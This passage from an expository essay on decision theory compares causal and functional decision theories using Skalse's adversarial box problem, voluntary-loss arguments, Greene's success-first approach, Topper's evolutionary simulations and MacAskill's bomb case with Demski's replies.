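| The same credences, for people who know their own theory | No | No |

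So a causal theorist still has to answer Skalse's argument if their only reason for dismissing the one-boxers' wealth is that one-boxers find more money in the boxes. Requiring the same credences answers both arguments, but it makes comparisons very hard to find, because people who know they follow different theories will often have different credences, at least about their own future choices.

### Whether the beaten theory chose wrongly

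Defenders of X could also accept the comparison and deny that X made a mistake, just as buying a lottery ticket can be irrational even if the ticket wins. Skalse points out that this analogy doesn't quite fit, because the lottery player lacks information, whereas the person in front of the boxes has enough information to deduce what they contain.

A better argument for taking the transparent box is that followers of X get $1,000 if X recommends it and nothing if X recommends the opaque box. But a follower of the rival theory who takes the opaque box and finds $2,000 doesn't seem to have chosen wrongly either. The rational choice would then depend on which theory a person already follows. Skalse doubts that anyone can make sense of this without saying that the two people face different problems, which is the previous reply again.

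This argument also favors one-boxing, because it compares what a theory's followers would get under different recommendations and lets the contents of the box vary with the recommendation. A theory that recommends one-boxing then does better in Newcomb's problem, since its followers usually find the million. A causal theorist instead holds the contents fixed, so if the opaque box in Skalse's problem holds $2,000, leaving it there costs the agent $1,000.

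Whichever reply is best, losing to a rival in a single problem can't be enough to refute a theory. If it were, Skalse's construction would refute every theory that permits at least one option in every problem, including the rivals. So one-boxers can't just point out that they leave Newcomb's problem richer. They also need to explain why losing there counts against a theory when losing in Skalse's problem doesn't.

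### Doing worse than a rival and losing by choice

Oesterheld and Conitzer think it unrealistic to expect any theory to earn the highest possible payoff in every situation. They object instead to voluntary loss, where a person loses money but could have walked away losing nothing. Someone who thinks one-boxing is right might still follow causal decision theory, because they will almost certainly never meet Newcomb's predictor and so expect to lose almost nothing. Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that this excuse is weaker for voluntary losses, since others can profit by causing them.

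Oesterheld and Conitzer say that problems which reward the followers of a rival theory do not provide a general way to make someone lose money voluntarily. A version of Skalse's problem with different prizes shows why. It has no transparent box, and the opaque box costs $1,000 but still holds $2,000 only if X forbids taking it. Anyone may refuse the box and keep their money.

| X's advice | Buyer's result | Refuser's result |
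|---|---|---|
| Forbids buying | Gains $1,000 | $0 |
| Permits buying | Loses $1,000 | $0 |

If X forbids buying, its followers miss a profit but lose nothing. Only a theory that permits buying can lead its followers to a loss, so this trap doesn't work against every theory.

No other trap could do so either. One possible rule permits only options with no possible loss whenever such an option is available. A loss is voluntary only if the person could have avoided it, and whenever they could, this rule requires them to. A problem can still fine everyone who follows the rule, but that loss isn't voluntary, because they can't escape the fine by choosing differently. The rule is still a terrible guide, since it forbids paying a dollar for a 99.9% chance of a million. A theory can therefore avoid all voluntary losses without being a good theory.

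The altered problem also shows why the Adversarial Offer needs two boxes. With only one box, a causal theorist could think it was probably empty, refuse to buy it, and so lose nothing.

But the distinction depends on what counts as zero. The altered problem is the original with $1,000 subtracted from every result, and if a dollar is worth the same throughout, the subtraction doesn't affect the choices of an expected utility maximizer. So taking an empty box instead of a sure $1,000 is as bad a choice as paying $1,000 for an empty box when one could refuse. If the fault lies in accepting less than a sure alternative, then choosing a box over the $40 envelope in Spencer and Wells's Frustrater is a fault of the same kind, although nobody leaves with less money than they brought. A seller who wants to make a profit has more reason to care where zero is than someone judging whether the choice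 was rational.

### Averaging over many problems

If every theory loses in some problem, an obvious next step is to add up each theory's results across all problems. Suppose theory X always takes the transparent box in problems like Skalse's, and theory Y always takes the opaque one. Each problem below is built around one of the two theories.

| | Follower of X gets | Follower of Y gets |
|---|---|---|
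| Problem built around X | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Problem built around Y | $1,000 | $0 |

If a proportion w of the problems are built around X, a follower of X averages $1,000 and a follower of Y averages $2,000w. Y does better than X if w is above 1/2 and worse if it is below. Which theory is better therefore depends on how common each problem is, as well as on what the theories recommend.

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, defends judging theories by results and compares a decision theorist to a pharmacist testing a drug. The tester varies one thing, holds fixed whatever does not depend on it, and sees what happens to the patients. Greene thinks the dispute over Newcomb's problem is about what to vary. Taking both boxes brings $1,000 more if the tester varies the act, but theories that recommend one-boxing bring far more if the tester varies the theory a person uses, because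 the predictor responds to that change.

Greene's approach does not favor whatever correlates with success. Suppose a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. Changing a person's decision theory has no effect on the lesion, so people who follow a theory that forbids smoking lose the pleasure without reducing their risk of cancer.

These experiments are imaginary, so the tester has to decide what world to run them in. Greene imagines a situation in which the person's beliefs are accurate, so that an event they give a probability of 0.9 really has that chance of happening. The tester also assumes unlimited powers of calculation and excludes rewards that depend essentially on which theory a person uses. That exclusion, as Greene words it, doesn't rule out Skalse's problem, because the prizes depend on what X recommends but not on whether the chooser follows X. Greene suspects that no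 theory is best in every acceptable experiment.

Greene would rank theories for people with limited time and ability by a weighted average of their success across a fixed set of problems. The ranking then depends on the choice of problems and weights. A theory that is quick to use will do well if most of the problems have tight deadlines, but a more careful theory may do better otherwise.

### A simulated population

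Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, let simulated agents compete instead of assigning weights directly. In each generation, agents played a game many times and added up their winnings. The program then copied 1% of the agents, choosing successful ones more often, and removed 1%, choosing unsuccessful ones more often. It also gave a random 0.1% a new type, so that a type that had died out could reappear.

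The main game was a prisoner's dilemma. Players got 7 each if both cooperated and 4 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the cooperator got 1. A third of the 10,000 agents always defected (as causal decision theory recommends), a third always cooperated, and a third followed functional decision theory. Each player received a signal of the other's type that was right 90% of the time. Functional agents cooperated when the signal indicated another functional agent and defected otherwise. Their expected payoff in the first generation was 6.8, compared with 6.1 for defectors and 3.1 for cooperators, and they came to dominate the population.

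Functional agents also took over when 90% of the population began as defectors, but only because random changes of type kept adding to their numbers. Without those changes, defectors continued to outnumber them by about nine to one. When the signal was right 60% of the time or less, functional agents never found it worthwhile to cooperate, so they spread no faster than defectors. They needed a signal accuracy of about 65% to gain an advantage.

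Topper also ran a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Functional agents quickly took over when the predictor was 99% accurate and the prizes were 10,000 and 1,000. When Topper chose the prizes and the predictor's accuracy at random, functional agents quickly dominated in three of the first six runs. In the last game, players tried to guess two thirds of the average guess, and the population settled at about 78% functional and 22% causal agents. Topper had programmed the causal agents to ignore one another when estimating the average, and admits that their behavior was therefore "perhaps rather shallow".

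The results show that functional decision theory can spread where agents can read one another, but they aren't a neutral comparison of decision theories. Topper left out evidential decision theory, partly because it is unpopular, and chose games in which the agents' choices are correlated or somebody predicts them. The prisoner's dilemma also fails the usual test of fairness, because how a functional partner treats an agent depends on the agent's type and not on what the agent does. The partner cooperates 90% of the time with another functional agent but only 5% of the time with an agent who always cooperates, even though the agent who always cooperates treats the partner at least as well.

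Selection doesn't remove the need for weights either. The weight of each kind of encounter depends on how many agents of each type there are, which changes from one generation to the next. The experimenter still chooses the games, the prizes and the starting population.

### Judging the process that leads to a problem

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, also thinks any plausible theory should recommend the option with the better outcome when a person knows what each option will bring. In MacAskill's example, someone must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn them to death, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, put the bomb in Left because she predicted that the person would take Right. She would have put no bomb there if she had predicted Left. Functional decision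 theory recommends Left, although the person can see the bomb.

The researcher Abram Demski replies in a comment on the critique that anyone who states a decision problem should also say how agents come to be in it. Demski calls this process the "construction" and judges agents by how well they do across all of it. Suppose the predictor simulates the person looking at a bomb. Someone who would take Left anyway will almost never find a real bomb there and so usually pays nothing, while someone who would take Right always pays $100. Before the prediction, Left is the better policy unless burning to death is more than a trillion trillion times as bad as losing $100.

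Another comment on the critique points out that the case doesn't specify what the simulated person sees. If the simulated person sees an empty Left box, the best policy is to take Left when it is empty and Right when it contains a bomb. The predictor will then almost always leave the bomb out, and on the rare occasions when she is wrong, the real person pays $100 and lives. So the right choice for someone looking at a bomb depends on a detail of the prediction process they can't see.

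MacAskill also objects to judging choices by the probabilities a person started with. Suppose someone expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but has since tasted both and prefers hummus. Judged by their original expectations, they would seem to do better by ordering avocado. Demski answers that the process being judged includes the tasting, so we should compare rules for what to order after it. Even by the original probabilities, ordering whichever sandwich one turns out to prefer is better than always ordering avocado.

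That answers the objection about sandwiches, but the original probabilities still act as weights. In the bomb case they come from the stated error rate, but most choices have no stated error rate. Demski's preferred theory, updateless decision theory, uses the agent's own prior, meaning its probabilities before it observes anything. Calling a policy best by that standard is much like letting a theory set its own weights, and an agent with an absurd prior can meet that standard.

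### Who could set the weights

A designer could weight problems by how likely a program is to meet them. This gives the weights a factual basis, but it makes the result depend on the program's environment. MacAskill illustrates this with a parent deciding which theory to hope a child will adopt. If people burn followers of functional decision theory at the stake, the parent should hope for any other theory. Excluding that world as unfair would give the parent worse advice, even if it gave philosophers a better comparison of the theories.

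Philosophers who want a ranking for all possible environments can't rely on such facts. Giving every problem equal weight doesn't help, because the ranking then depends on how one counts problems. If a set contains one version of Newcomb's problem and one of Skalse's, the two count equally. Adding ten more versions of Newcomb's problem with slightly different prizes makes it count eleven times as much as Skalse's.

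Even a single problem can require weights. For example, Meacham's cohesive decision theory judges strategies by a person's initial credences. Greene tests it on a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor makes the prediction at noon on 1 July 2017. The causal calculation favors one-boxing before that moment and two-boxing after it. With a nearly perfect predictor, one-boxing is therefore better overall only if the initial probability of being before the prediction is above about 0.001. Greene doubts that anyone could say what probability a person with no evidence should give to being before that moment.
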